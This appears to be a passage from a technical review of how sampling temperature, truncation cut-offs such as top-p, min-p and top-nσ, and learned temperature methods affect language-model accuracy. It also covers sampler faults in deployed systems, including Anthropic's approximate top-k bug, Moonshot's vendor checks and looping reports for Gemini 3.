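High temperatures cause a different failure. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, tested thirteen open models with up to 12 billion weights, all with reasoning off. The tests sampled three answers to each of 50 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 50 from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six models lost 17 to 38 points on MMLU-Pro, and the other seven lost at most 10. Only one model had lost much accuracy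 by temperature 1.0.

The six fragile models lost correct answers mostly because more of their outputs ran to the length limit or never gave a readable answer. The share of such outputs rose by 26 to 78 points, while the share that finished with a wrong answer did not rise. A typical failure began sensibly, drifted and ended in a string of unrelated words. The outputs that Llama-3.1-8B finished at 1.3 were about as accurate as its greedy answers to the same questions, but only 19 of 150 on MMLU-Pro finished properly.

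Even the sturdier models broke down further up the range. La Rosa took three models to temperature 2, with these results on GSM8K:

| Temperature | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 77% | 93% | 92% |
| 1.3 | 45% | 89% | 89% |
| 1.5 | 9% | 69% | 77% |
| 1.7 | 1% | 23% | 49% |
| 2.0 | 0% | 2% | 8% |

On MMLU-Pro, where answers are about twice as long, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B had already fallen to about 25% at temperature 1.5. If each token carries a small risk of derailing the text, longer answers should break down at lower temperatures. Ordinary chat models show this failure without long reasoning, so it can occur without any special dependence on the sampler used to train a reasoning model. The largest drops are far too large to be noise, and La Rosa reproduced one of them, in Llama-3.2-3B, with different serving software and full-precision weights.

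### How cut-offs move the breaking point

La Rosa also tested cut-offs other than top-p and top-k. Min-p keeps every token that has at least a set fraction of the top token's probability, here 5%. Top-nσ works on the logits and keeps tokens within a set number of standard deviations of the highest one. At temperature 1.3, Llama-3.1-8B scored as follows on MMLU-Pro, averaged over four levels of numerical precision:

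| Cut-off | Accuracy at 1.3 |
|---|---|
| None | 7.0% |
| Top-p 0.95, after temperature | 16.0% |
| Top-k 40 | 26.8% |
| Top-p 0.95, before temperature | 37.5% |
| Min-p 0.05, after temperature | 39.5% |
| Top-nσ 1.0 | 48.8% |

The model scored 47.8% at temperature 0.7 with no cut-off, so the best cut-off fully reversed the drop caused by the higher temperature. Top-nσ also prevented a collapse in all three models up to temperature 2.

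At a temperature of 1.3, the order in which temperature and top-p were applied changed accuracy by more than 20 points. This temperature moves probability to unlikely tokens. If top-p comes afterwards, it keeps 95% of the altered distribution, including many tokens it would have removed from the original. Serving programs differ in the order they use, so the same temperature and top-p can produce very different results in two programs. llama.cpp, the program in La Rosa's main tests, applies top-p first by default. At temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, the order changed accuracy by at most 4 points in the seven models of the main comparison.

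In a more extreme test, *Min-k Sampling* (2026) found that Llama-3-70B's accuracy on algebra problems with top-p fell from 74.0% at temperature 1 to zero at temperature 10. With the paper's own cut-off, which selects the surviving tokens independently of temperature, the model still scored 73.6% at temperature 10. The surviving tokens are almost equally likely at that temperature, since even a logit gap of 2 gives odds of only 1.2 to 1. This suggests that most of the damage at high temperatures comes from the tail of unlikely tokens, and that the order in which the model ranks its leading candidates matters much less.

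On the six more robust models that La Rosa tested with cut-offs, no cut-off clearly improved on plain sampling at ordinary temperatures (0.7 or 1.0). The largest gain in 96 comparisons was 3.3 points, though the true gain could be as high as 9 points within the confidence bound.

### Reasoning models at high temperatures

There is less evidence on reasoning models at temperatures above 1. La Rosa ran a small check on Qwen3-8B with reasoning on. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, the model's GSM8K score went from 94% to 96%, but its MMLU-Pro score fell from 56% to 46%. With reasoning off, its MMLU-Pro score had fallen by only 2.7 points.

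The comparison is useful because both modes use the same weights, and it again suggests that length is the cause. But the developer may have trained the two modes with different sampler settings, so the comparison doesn't rule out a mismatch. The sample was also small, with 25 questions and two answers to each, and the confidence interval for the drop runs from 2 to 20 points.

Other results suggest that the temperature at which output breaks down differs greatly between reasoning models. The limits that An and colleagues found before training ranged from 0.7 for a 7-billion-weight model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 to 1.4 for Qwen3-4B. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) tested four models at temperatures of 1.99 or 2. Accuracy fell substantially in most of them, though R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was almost unaffected. DeepSeek-V3 produced nonsense in one of its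 two runs.

That last result is surprising for a model closely related to the one that weakened at 0.7. Size may account for some of the difference. According to the paper, three of its models accepted only values below 2, which suggests that the researchers used a hosted interface. Such an interface could have applied its own cut-off or altered the temperature. With so few runs, the result is weak evidence that reasoning models in general can tolerate a temperature of 2.

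### Little or no change between 0 and 1

Many tests of temperatures between 0 and 1 find no effect. The best-known early one, by Renze and Guven in 2024, found that temperature made no difference on multiple-choice problems, according to La Rosa. *EVALOOOP* (2025) had thirteen models repeatedly turn programs into descriptions and back, and counted how many rounds the code kept working. The average was 6.38 rounds with greedy decoding and 6.37 with sampling. This makes a general effect unlikely, though the averages could hide gains in some models and losses in others.

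*Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative recent null result. It asked four models 1,094 questions about obscure facts on which sources disagree, such as Mother Teresa's date of birth, and checked whether each model recalled both versions. The models were two from Alibaba's Qwen family, Google's Gemma-4-31B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Between temperatures 0 and 1, the share of answers that gave both versions changed by at most 0.46 percentage points in any model, or about five questions, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

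Pan and colleagues normally run all four models with reasoning on and at a temperature of 1, so greedy decoding (temperature 0) was a large change. They count a failed generation as a failed answer, and three of the four models had slightly fewer failures at temperature 0, so loops can't have been common. This is good evidence against the idea that every reasoning model needs its recommended temperature. It is weaker evidence about hard mathematics, because recalling a date takes few steps that depend on earlier ones, and more reasoning does little for a model that never learned the fact.

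*Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 at five temperatures from 0 to 1 on finding faults in written engineering requirements. The median F1 score, which combines the share of real faults the model found with the share of its reports that were correct, ranged from 0.32 to 0.37 with no trend. Results still varied from run to run at temperature 0. OpenAI lets users set a temperature for GPT-5.4 only when reasoning is off, so the model presumably answered without reasoning.

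*On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* reports the most precise null result. Qwen3-4B's average accuracy on five benchmarks was nearly the same at all twelve temperatures tested, from 0.1 to 1.2. The researchers generated 1,024 answers per question at each temperature, which keeps sampling noise on a 30-question test to at most about 0.3 points. They seem to have run the model without its long reasoning in the main experiments, and mention turning it on only for a separate comparison.

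Temperature matters below 1 for some tasks, even in models that don't reason at length. *The Communication Bottleneck* (2026) had Phi-4 write out nested expressions as text and then reconstruct them. Accuracy was 35.7% with greedy decoding, 30.7% at temperature 0.4 and 13.9% at 1.0. Results varied too little across five runs at each temperature for noise to explain the drop. Accuracy hardly fell on expressions nested two levels deep, but it fell from 34.6% to 12.7% on those nested five deep.

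The task allows almost no variation, and deeper expressions require more correct tokens in a row, much as in the earlier calculation with 10,000 steps. Reinforcement learning is therefore not needed to explain why Phi-4 does better with greedy decoding. The effect of greedy decoding also depends heavily on the task. Phi-4, a chat model, does best on this task with greedy decoding, while the reasoning model built from it loops in 43% of its greedy answers to AIME problems.

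### Different temperatures for different problems

Average accuracy can stay flat across temperatures while results on individual questions change. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* found that models solved the easy problems at every temperature but solved some hard problems only at particular ones. For example, Qwen3-4B solved one AIME problem, counting the zeros of a nested sine function, in 2 of 1,024 attempts at temperature 0.7 and in none at 0.9. Across four models and five benchmarks, pooling the attempts from all temperatures raised the share of problems solved at least once by an average of 7.3 percentage points over temperature 0.6 alone.

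Chance could explain much of this. If the true success rate on the sine problem were 2 in 1,024 at both temperatures, 1,024 attempts would still produce no successes about 14% of the time. With twelve temperatures and many hard problems, such gaps are bound to appear. The 7.3-point average also comes from comparing the pooled attempts with one twelfth as many attempts at a single temperature.

The researchers ran a fairer comparison for Qwen3-4B on AIME 2025. They made 13,312 attempts (13 × 1,024) per problem at one temperature and solved no more problems than with the first 1,024. Spreading attempts across temperatures solved two more of the 30 problems. They also had GPT-5 check the reasoning on problems the model rarely solved, to exclude lucky guesses. The effect may well be real, but the controlled evidence for it consists of two additional problems solved by one model.

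If this finding is real, it is evidence against a single correct serving temperature, whether set by the training recipe or the type of task, because the best temperature would vary between problems in the same competition. An operator could benefit only with many attempts per problem and a reliable way to recognise a correct one, since the average result of a single attempt is the same across temperatures.

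### Whether reinforcement learning makes models less sensitive

If reinforcement learning makes a model more certain, it should also make the model less sensitive to temperature. The earlier high-temperature results from An and colleagues and from *One-shot Entropy Minimization* partly support this.

There is less evidence that reinforcement learning has an effect at low temperatures. The reinforcement learning that turned Phi-4-reasoning into Phi-4-reasoning-plus barely changed the looping rate. Pipis and colleagues describe that training as light, so a longer run might have done more. QwQ-32B's low looping rate suggests that reinforcement learning may help, but QwQ-32B is also much larger than the OpenThinker models trained to imitate it, and size alone reduces looping.

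Training after pretraining can change how a model responds to high temperatures. Hermes-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B come from the same pretrained weights, but different organisations trained them further. In La Rosa's test, raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.3 lowered Hermes's MMLU-Pro score by 19 points and Llama's by 38. The test can't show which part of the training caused the difference, or whether any sampler setting was involved.

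Models trained for the same job can also respond differently to temperature. In *A2Search*, Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2025) compared three models with 7 billion weights that answer questions by searching, at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.0. They sampled six answers per question at each temperature and scored the answers in groups of three. Search-R1 was stable, and its groups contained the correct answer more often as the temperature rose. ReSearch did best between 0.4 and 0.6, while AFM-MHQA got worse on both measures as the temperature rose. Most of these differences don't show in the averages over the three models, where recall stayed between 26.2% and 27.4% at every temperature.

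Zhang and colleagues suggest that sensitivity varies because the models' training objectives differ. Different training temperatures could also explain it, but the paper doesn't compare them, and the test changed only the serving settings. Without the crossed design described earlier, nobody can tell whether ReSearch peaks near 0.5 because of the temperature used for its training rollouts or for some other reason.

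All these tests could have missed a modest mismatch effect. Liu and colleagues' starting model lost only 3.0 points between 0.6 and 1.0, and any change in that loss after training would probably be small too. La Rosa's confidence interval for a single model often spans about 15 points, which is too wide to detect a modest effect. The runs with 1,024 answers per question were precise enough, but they apparently left out the long reasoning where a mismatch should do the most damage.

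## Models that learn their own temperature

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose the temperature in advance. They can also train a program to pick temperatures that lead to right answers. *Read the Room Before Your Model Generates* (2026) traces the idea to a 2020 method that learned a separate temperature for every token in the vocabulary, depending on the context. A 2024 method predicted either one temperature for the whole answer or a new one for each token.

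Some of these methods use the learned temperature only to sample rollouts and then discard it, so the finished model still needs an ordinary temperature setting. In other methods, the model keeps setting its own temperature as it answers users, which makes the sampler part of the finished system.

### A temperature learned only for training

At each training step, Dang and colleagues' program draws a temperature from a learned distribution over ten values, from 0.6 to 1.5. It samples eight rollouts at that temperature for each of 32 questions and updates the weights as usual. It then calculates how probable each rollout would have been at each of the ten temperatures. This takes no new rollouts, because the same logits can be divided by any temperature.

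As the temperature rises, a rollout's probability normally climbs to a single peak and then falls. Suppose the model chooses between "so", "but" and "wait" ten times, with the same logits as before. A rollout with eight "so"s, one "but" and one "wait" is most probable at a temperature of about 0.75. Replacing one "so" with a second "wait" moves the peak to 1.2. If the second rollout is right and the first is wrong, the program becomes more likely to draw 1.2 next time and less likely to draw 0.75.

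The program divides each rollout's advantage among ten temperatures, giving most of it to those that make the rollout most probable. It then averages the results over the batch, combines these averages with those from earlier steps, and converts them into probabilities.

One of Dang and colleagues' measurements raises a doubt about this signal. They measured the temperature at which each rollout was most probable. For most rollouts sampled at 1.5, it was well below 1.5, and for most sampled at 0.9, it was well above 0.9. They conclude that sampling at either extreme makes good rollouts rarer. But long texts sampled at 1.5 should, on average, be most probable at a temperature close to 1.5, so some of the gap may come from a difference between the program that sampled the text and the one that scored it.

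The 1.5-billion-weight model averaged 44.5% with the learned temperature and 42.6% with the best constant temperature. It solved 63.8% of problems at least once in eight attempts with the learned temperature, compared with 62.1% with the constant one. On a test of commonsense reasoning, a 3-billion-weight model scored 76.1% with the method and 75.1% without it. Training took just under ten hours with or without the method. Dang and colleagues discard the learned distribution after training, so an operator would receive ordinary weights.

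The method also has its own settings, and scores varied more with these than with the choice of constant temperature. Six versions, with different smoothing and different ways of drawing the temperature, scored from 40.9% to 44.5%, while the three constant temperatures scored from 41.6% to 42.6%. The headline gain compares the best of the six versions with the best of the three constants, which favors the learned method.

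### A new temperature within the answer

*Look Inward to Explore Outward* trains the temperature and the weights together. It adds a small network, called a head, that reads the internal vector from which the model computes its logits. For each token:

1. The head outputs three numbers. One gives the probability of changing the temperature at this token, and the other two shape a distribution over new temperatures between 0.6 and 1.5.
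2. The program draws a new temperature or keeps the previous one.
3. The sampler divides the logits by that temperature and picks a token.

If the finished rollout is correct, training makes both its tokens and its temperature choices more probable. Training alternates between updating the model's weights with the temperatures fixed and updating the temperature head with the tokens fixed.

The researchers trained two Qwen3 base models on 7,500 mathematics problems. These are the average scores on six mathematics benchmarks, with eight attempts per problem:

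| Temperature | 1.7 billion weights | 4 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 27.7% | 37.6% |
| 1.0 | 28.9% | 38.5% |
| 1.2 | 29.4% | 39.6% |
| Falling from 1.2 towards 0.1 within each answer | 29.4% | 39.7% |
| Dang and colleagues' method | 28.3% | 38.8% |
| Learned for each token | 30.5% | 40.9% |

The learned temperature beat the best constant by 1.1 points on the smaller model and 1.3 on the larger. However, the best constant was the highest one tested, while the learned temperature could go up to 1.5. A constant of 1.4 might have narrowed the gap.

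The advantage was larger for the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts. On the three benchmarks with this measure, the larger model reached 73.5%, compared with 68.4% for the best constant temperature. On AIME 2024, its average score was 19.2% instead of 14.6%, a difference of only 11 correct answers out of 240.

Each model kept its own temperature method in testing, so the head is part of the served system. The researchers apparently tested the constant-temperature models at their training temperatures, so those scores mix the effects of training and serving. The learned-temperature scores mix them too, and the researchers don't report how the jointly trained weights perform at a constant temperature without the head, so the gain could come from better weights, better sampling or both.

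Simpler versions of the head did not reliably beat a constant temperature. On three benchmarks, the smaller model scored 35.9% when the head chose one temperature for each question, less than the 37.2% it scored with a constant of 1.2. The larger model scored 47.9% when the head drew a new temperature at every token, compared with 48.8% for the same constant. Only the full version, which can leave the temperature unchanged, beat the constant at both model sizes.

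The model learned to use higher temperatures on harder problems, and its temperatures tended to fall as an answer went on. They peaked at words such as "assume" and "consider", where the reasoning can change direction, and dropped during arithmetic. Late in training, the model's answers were 30–40% longer than those of the constant-temperature model, which averaged about 650 tokens. The extra working may account for some of the gain. Even the longer answers are very short for a reasoning model, so the result may not carry over to answers of 20,000 tokens.

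Dang and colleagues' method scored below the best constant temperature at both sizes in this comparison. The test may not be fair to the method, because the researchers drew temperatures with a top-p of 0.9. Dang and colleagues had found 0.7 better, and in their experiments 0.9 gave 43.0%, only 0.4 points above the best constant temperature.

The head made the smaller model take about 13% longer to train. It slowed generation by about 2% with 4,000 tokens of context and 5% with 24,000.

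### Heads for a finished model

In *The End of Manual Decoding*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) train only two small heads and leave the model's weights unchanged. Their method, AutoDeco, predicts a temperature for each token and then a top-p that depends on that temperature. Unlike the first two methods, it is used only during serving, not to train the model.

AutoDeco learns from about 6,000 sampled solutions to mathematics problems, without reinforcement learning. At each position, training adjusts the heads to make the solution's next token more probable. A lower temperature does this when the token is the model's first choice, perhaps "so", while a higher one helps when it is an unlikely token, perhaps "wait". The temperature head therefore learns to predict how reliable the model's first choice is.

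Top-p complicates the training because a small change in the threshold usually has no effect but occasionally removes a token, which leaves no useful gradient. Wang and colleagues therefore train with a gradual cut-off, in which a token 0.1 beyond the threshold keeps about 5% of its weight. They also ignore a large share of the positions where the model's first choice is already right, because those positions would push the predicted temperature towards zero.

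They tested four models on four mathematics benchmarks and four general ones, which cover science questions, a multiple-choice exam, code and instruction following. The constant in this table is a temperature of 1 with no cut-off:

| Model | Mathematics, constant | Mathematics, AutoDeco | General, constant | General, AutoDeco |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 42.6% | 46.1% | 46.4% | 49.7% |
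| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 34.8% | 37.4% | 45.1% | 46.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 56.1% | 56.5% | 69.0% | 70.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.6% | 59.4% |

(Wang and colleagues give R1-Distill's gain on the general benchmarks as 4.4 points, but their four individual scores average to a gain of 1.6.)

The gain in mathematics was smallest for the Qwen3 model, which doesn't reason at length. Wang and colleagues suggest that its shorter answers make it less sensitive to sampling. This explanation matches the pattern in the serving experiments.

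A fixed temperature of 1 may be a poor choice for some of these models, so Wang and colleagues also searched for the best fixed settings. For each benchmark, they tried temperatures in steps of 0.1 and then did the same for top-p, using the test questions. No operator could do this in practice, because it requires knowing the answers. AutoDeco scored within one point of the best fixed settings on every model and benchmark.

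The constant in the table is the same as OpenAI's recommended settings for gpt-oss. With these settings, gpt-oss-20b scored 69.6% on AIME, compared with 72.3% for AutoDeco. If the best constant from the search was within a point of AutoDeco, it scored at least 71.3%. OpenAI's settings were therefore probably not the best constant for this test, though scores varied by more than a point between repeated runs.

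AutoDeco adds 1–2% to generation time. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues trained it further to adjust the temperature in response to requests in the prompt. Asking for low diversity lowered the average temperature from 0.72 to 0.61, but asking for no randomness did not bring it close to zero. They left this feature out of the heads they released.

Su, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Adaptive LLM Decoding*, got much larger gains from a similar design. They also left the weights unchanged, but trained the temperature choice by reinforcement learning on right and wrong answers. (*Adaptive Decoding via Test-Time Policy Learning for Self-Improving Generation* (2026) likewise uses reinforcement learning to train a sampler for an unchanged model.)

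One version picks sampler settings once for each question. It improved Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the MATH benchmark by 1.2 to 2.1 points over the best constant settings. The other picks one of four temperatures at each token. With ordinary prompts, it reached 80.8% accuracy, compared with 71.3% for greedy decoding, the best of the four constant temperatures. When some prompts also asked for step-by-step reasoning, accuracy rose from 72.1% to 82.3%.

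The best constant setting from a much wider set scored 71.7% with ordinary prompts, so greedy decoding was not an unusually weak baseline. Part of the gain may come from managing length, because the program also receives the number of tokens left before the limit. Without this information, accuracy was about 78%, still more than six points above greedy decoding. A version that received only the next token's entropy scored 72.0%, so the useful information must lie elsewhere in the model's internal state.

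Su and colleagues may have found a much larger gain than Wang and colleagues did with AutoDeco because they used reinforcement learning, which rewards temperatures that lead to a correct final answer. AutoDeco's training rewards only a match with the next token. However, the larger gain comes from one model on one benchmark, while AutoDeco's gains come from four models on eight benchmarks.

### How much a constant temperature loses

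| Method | Are the weights trained with it? | Is it used in serving? | Gain over the best constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dang and colleagues | Yes | No | 1.9 points |
| *Look Inward to Explore Outward* | Yes | Yes | 1.1 to 1.3 points |
| Wang and colleagues | No | Yes | Within 1 point either way |
| Su and colleagues, per question | No | Yes | 1.2 to 2.1 points |
| Su and colleagues, per token | No | Yes | 9.5 to 10.2 points |

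A well-chosen constant temperature seems to lose little, since most of the gains from learning the temperature are below two points and the baselines could often have been stronger. But if Su and colleagues' per-token result holds for other models, a constant temperature would be a compromise that substantially reduces performance.

A good fixed temperature is hard to find because the best value depends on the task. Llama-Nemotron-8B did best with a temperature of 0.8 and top-p of 0.9 on one mathematics benchmark, but with a temperature of 0.3 and top-p of 0.6 on science questions. A developer who uses one temperature for every request will get worse results on some of them. AutoDeco's main benefit is that developers don't have to search for the right value.

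The experiments with unchanged weights are also evidence that a model doesn't need a constant temperature. gpt-oss and R1-Distill had never trained with AutoDeco's heads, yet they did slightly better when the temperature varied from token to token. This is weaker evidence about raising or lowering the temperature throughout an answer, because at many tokens the model is nearly certain and temperature has almost no effect.

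### Commercial models

None of the developers' documents describes a served commercial model that learns its own temperature. However, Kim writes in *Claude Opus 4.7*, a guide for programmers, that the model "manages its own sampling internally" according to the effort level and the difficulty of the task. Kim cites no source at Anthropic. Kim checked which settings Anthropic's Python library accepts, but that can't show how the sampler works on Anthropic's servers.

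Anthropic describes effort as a control for depth of thinking, speed and cost, without mentioning temperature. Its published rules for Opus 4.7 refer to default sampler values, which suggests that the values are constant. OpenAI and Moonshot AI give fixed values for the models whose sampling settings they restrict.

Google's advice for Gemini 3 also suggests a constant temperature. In the Google forum thread *Cant change temperature using Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in AI Studio*, Manuel_Cojulun asked whether the missing control was a bug and was told it was intentional, because Google recommends keeping the default. Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores the operator's temperature, and Google hasn't published what it uses instead. That model could use a learned temperature, but no evidence of one has appeared.

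## Reports from deployed systems

Reports from deployed systems vary greatly in quality. Unlike in a controlled experiment, the sampler, the hardware and the text sent to the model can all change in the same week, and users see only the output. Some reports come from engineers who could inspect the servers, some from a company with a commercial interest in the result, and many from users whose only evidence was their own failed requests.

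### A sampler that dropped the best token

In August 2025, a growing number of users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, traces the decline to three faults in its serving systems. One sent some requests to the wrong servers. Another occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that didn't belong, such as Thai characters in an English answer. The third was in the step that selects the most probable tokens.

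Claude samples with top-p, typically at 0.99 or 0.999, so the sampler has to find the most probable tokens at every step. Some of Anthropic's servers spread each model across many Google TPU chips, which makes an exact sort slow. Anthropic instead used an approximate top-k operation, which is faster but can be inaccurate for the least probable tokens. For certain models and batch sizes (the number of requests processed together), a compiler bug made this operation return completely wrong results, sometimes leaving out the most probable token.

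This fault removed a token from the top of the ranking, whereas an ordinary cut-off removes tokens from the bottom. In the three-token example at temperature 1, losing "so" leaves "but" with a probability of 0.73 and "wait" with 0.27. The damage is worst when one token has nearly all the probability. If the only right token has a probability of 0.999, dropping it guarantees a mistake. Changing the temperature cannot guarantee a mistake here, because the right token stays at the top of the ranking.

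Anthropic had seen the same symptom in December 2024, when its TPU servers occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature 0. Parts of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and other parts used 32-bit numbers, so different parts could rank different tokens highest. Engineers added a workaround. In late August 2025 they rewrote the sampling code to fix the precision problem and removed the workaround, not knowing that it had also been hiding the bug in approximate top-k.

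| Model | Evidence that the bug affected it | When Anthropic removed the faulty code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | Confirmed | 4 September, after about ten days |
| Claude Opus 3 | User reports that fitted the bug | 12 September, after about 18 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Suspected, but engineers could not reproduce it | Later, as a precaution |

This is the best available evidence of a sampler fault in a deployed model, because the engineers isolated the bug in a short piece of code that reproduced it. Anthropic doesn't say what share of requests the bug affected, though it does report that the routing fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. The only model confirmed to be affected by the sampler bug, Haiku 3.5, is not a reasoning model, and losing the top token would hurt any model, however it was trained. The incident shows that the sampler can ruin an answer from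 good weights, but it isn't evidence that weights adapt to a particular sampler.

Users experienced all this as Claude getting worse, and they could not tell whether the cause was a fault in the sampler or a change to the weights. Anthropic denied that it lowers quality when demand is high. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, said the company had "a very bad month in terms of model reliability".

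Anthropic's tests did not catch the decline either, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. The top-k bug could also appear or disappear depending on which operations ran before it or whether debugging tools were on, and a prompt that failed once could work the next time.

A second developer found a sampler fault a few weeks later, this time in a reasoning model. Users of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, had complained of worse performance since around the launch of gpt-5-codex in September 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes the Codex team's week-long investigation. Codex uses constrained sampling, which lets the sampler pick only tokens that fit a required format. A bug in it produced token sequences that were unusual for the model, and the model sometimes changed language mid-sentence, as when an English explanation of some code ended in Korean.

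The team believes this sampler bug affected less than 0.25% of sessions, so it can account for only a small part of the complaints about Codex that autumn. They found no single large cause for the rest. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, and accuracy fell when Codex had to summarise a long conversation several times to make room for more text.

### Moonshot's checks on other providers

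Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi models, and many companies serve them. It advises benchmark testers to use its own interface because some third-party ones "show noticeable accuracy drift", but it gives no figures for the drift. It also advises them to set the temperature to 1.0 and top-p to 0.95, and to run each of the 30 problems in an AIME competition 32 times.

After Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking, users reported strange benchmark scores. Moonshot's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, from April 2026, attributes "a significant portion" of these cases to misused sampler settings. The company responded by enforcing a temperature of 1.0 and top-p of 0.95 whenever the model is thinking.

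Moonshot's parameter reference lists these fixed values without a reason, so this account is the clearest explanation of its motive. Operators were getting poor results at other settings, and Moonshot worried that people would mistake faulty serving for a weak model. The account is much weaker evidence of how sampling settings affect results, because Moonshot doesn't say which settings the testers had used, how far their scores fell or how many cases it examined. The account also doesn't explain why K2.6 has a fixed temperature when it isn't thinking.

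Even with the settings enforced, Moonshot still saw a large difference between results from its own interface and a third party's on one benchmark. Further tests showed that such differences were widespread.

Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* measures differences in tool calls, such as requests for a web search. It sends each provider 4,000 requests at a set temperature and compares the responses with those from Moonshot's interface. It reports an F1 score for how well the provider's responses agree with Moonshot's on when to call a tool, and the share of tool calls that follow the required format.

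Even Moonshot's interface doesn't agree perfectly with itself, because sampling is random. In repeated runs its F1 averaged 76% for K2 Thinking at temperature 1.0 and 84% for K2-0905, an earlier model that doesn't reason at length, at 0.6. Moonshot therefore set the pass marks at 73% and 80%. These are some of the results from November 2025:

| Provider or serving program | K2 Thinking, agreement | K2 Thinking, valid calls | K2-0905, agreement | K2-0905, valid calls |
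|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | Pass | 100% | Pass | 100% |
| DeepInfra | Pass | 86.9% | Pass | 100% |
| vLLM | Pass | 87.2% | Pass | 76.0% |
| Together | Pass | 84.6% | Pass | 72.0% |
| NovitaAI | 72.2% | 96.5% | Pass | 100% |
| Chutes | 68.1% | 83.1% | Pass | 96.7% |
| Groq | Not listed | Not listed | 69.5% | 100% |
| Nebius | Not listed | Not listed | 50.6% | 84.5% |

Most providers agreed with Moonshot on when to make calls about as well as Moonshot agreed with itself. The validity of their calls varied much more, and providers with more valid calls did not necessarily agree more with Moonshot. Groq's calls were all valid, for example, but it often made them at different times from Moonshot. Every provider received the same requested temperature, so that setting can't explain the gaps, but a provider could have ignored it or used a different top-p.

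vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* shows how large the other causes can be. An engineer ran the K2-0905 weights in vLLM and got 218 valid tool calls from the 4,000 requests, compared with 1,286 from Moonshot's interface. The biggest fault was in the text given to the model. vLLM was leaving out the marker that opens the model's turn, so the model carried on with the conversation as plain text and never began a proper reply. vLLM also inserted a stray piece of code wherever an earlier message was empty. A third fault came after sampling, when vLLM threw away good tool calls because their labels lacked an expected prefix.

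After Moonshot corrected the template that assembles the conversation, the number of valid calls rose from 218 to about 1,000. The engineer reports no change in temperature. An operator who had seen only the first result might well have wrongly blamed the weights or the sampler settings.

More than 300 calls still failed. In some cases, the model called a tool that had appeared earlier in the conversation but was not available for the current request. Moonshot's interface prevents this by blocking the tokens that would name an unavailable tool, which vLLM could not do at the time. This blocking is part of the sampler, so Moonshot's 100% score depends on its sampler as well as the model's weights. A provider can use the same weights, temperature and top-p and still score lower.

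Number precision can also differ, because providers can store a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. The small errors this causes may not show in short answers. Moonshot's newer test suite, described in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, uses AIME 2025 to catch them because AIME solutions are long. The suite tests image inputs, tool calls and coding separately, so a low score on one test suggests where the fault is. Moonshot published only its own scores with the suite, including 98.4% on AIME 2025.

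A provider must pass a check of its sampler settings before any of these tests. EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)* describes a version of this check for a general model-testing program. The program sends requests asking the model to say "OK", each with one setting attached, such as a temperature or a repetition penalty. To pass, the provider must accept the default values and reject any other value with error 400.

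The check shows whether a provider enforces Moonshot's temperature rule, but not how it samples. A provider that allows a temperature of 0.2 fails, however good its answers are at 1.0. A provider also fails if it accepts a request for 0.2 but silently samples at 1.0, even though Moonshot wants sampling at 1.0. One that rejects 0.2 but samples everything at 0.8 could pass.

Moonshot also sells access to Kimi and uses its own interface as the standard of correctness. If another provider's copy called tools more sensibly than Moonshot's, that provider's agreement score would fall. The vLLM engineer's experience independently confirms that serving differences can be very large. It remains unknown how much of the drift comes from temperature and top-p.

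### Loops in Gemini 3

Google warns that Gemini 3 may loop at temperatures below 1.0, and one report on its developer forum fits the warning. In *Gemini 3 Flash Preview*, Tommy_Asai described sending the model hundreds of programming problems. In 3–5% of requests, the model tested its answer on one number after another until it ran out of tokens. In one case it spent 15,356 tokens on reasoning. A forum helper could not reproduce the loop and asked for the exact configuration, which included a temperature of 0.0. Tommy_Asai was then advised to return to 1.0, because at 0.0 a model can get trapped on its most probable path.

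The diagnosis is plausible because the controlled experiments found the same mechanism. But another user in the thread saw the same loops in AI Studio, Google's website for trying out its models, and said they had not occurred when the model first came out. If that user's temperature had stayed the same, something else must have changed. A fair test of the diagnosis would have been to run all 386 problems in one of Tommy_Asai's problem sets at temperature 0.0 and again at 1.0, and count the loops.

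Other users reported loops with no sign of a lowered temperature. In *Infinite looping Thinking steps for Gemini 3 APIs*, a programmer said that about 30% of requests failed when long prompts asked for output in JSON, a structured data format. The model's reasoning repeatedly stated that its JSON would be valid, but the model never wrote any. Reducing the reasoning effort did not stop the loops, and the programmer moved the work to OpenAI. The post doesn't mention temperature, so the requests may well have used the default of 1.0.

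Users of Antigravity, Google's coding tool, described similar trouble in *Infinite loop bug while using the Gemini 3*. One reply suggested that the model was trying too hard to fix an unexpected error. A programmer who used the API thought instead that the interface was forcing the output into a JSON format and the model could not find a permitted token to finish with. Dropping the enforced format solved the problem in that programmer's application. If this explanation is right, the sampler caused those loops, as it caused the language switches in Codex, but through its format rules rather than its temperature.

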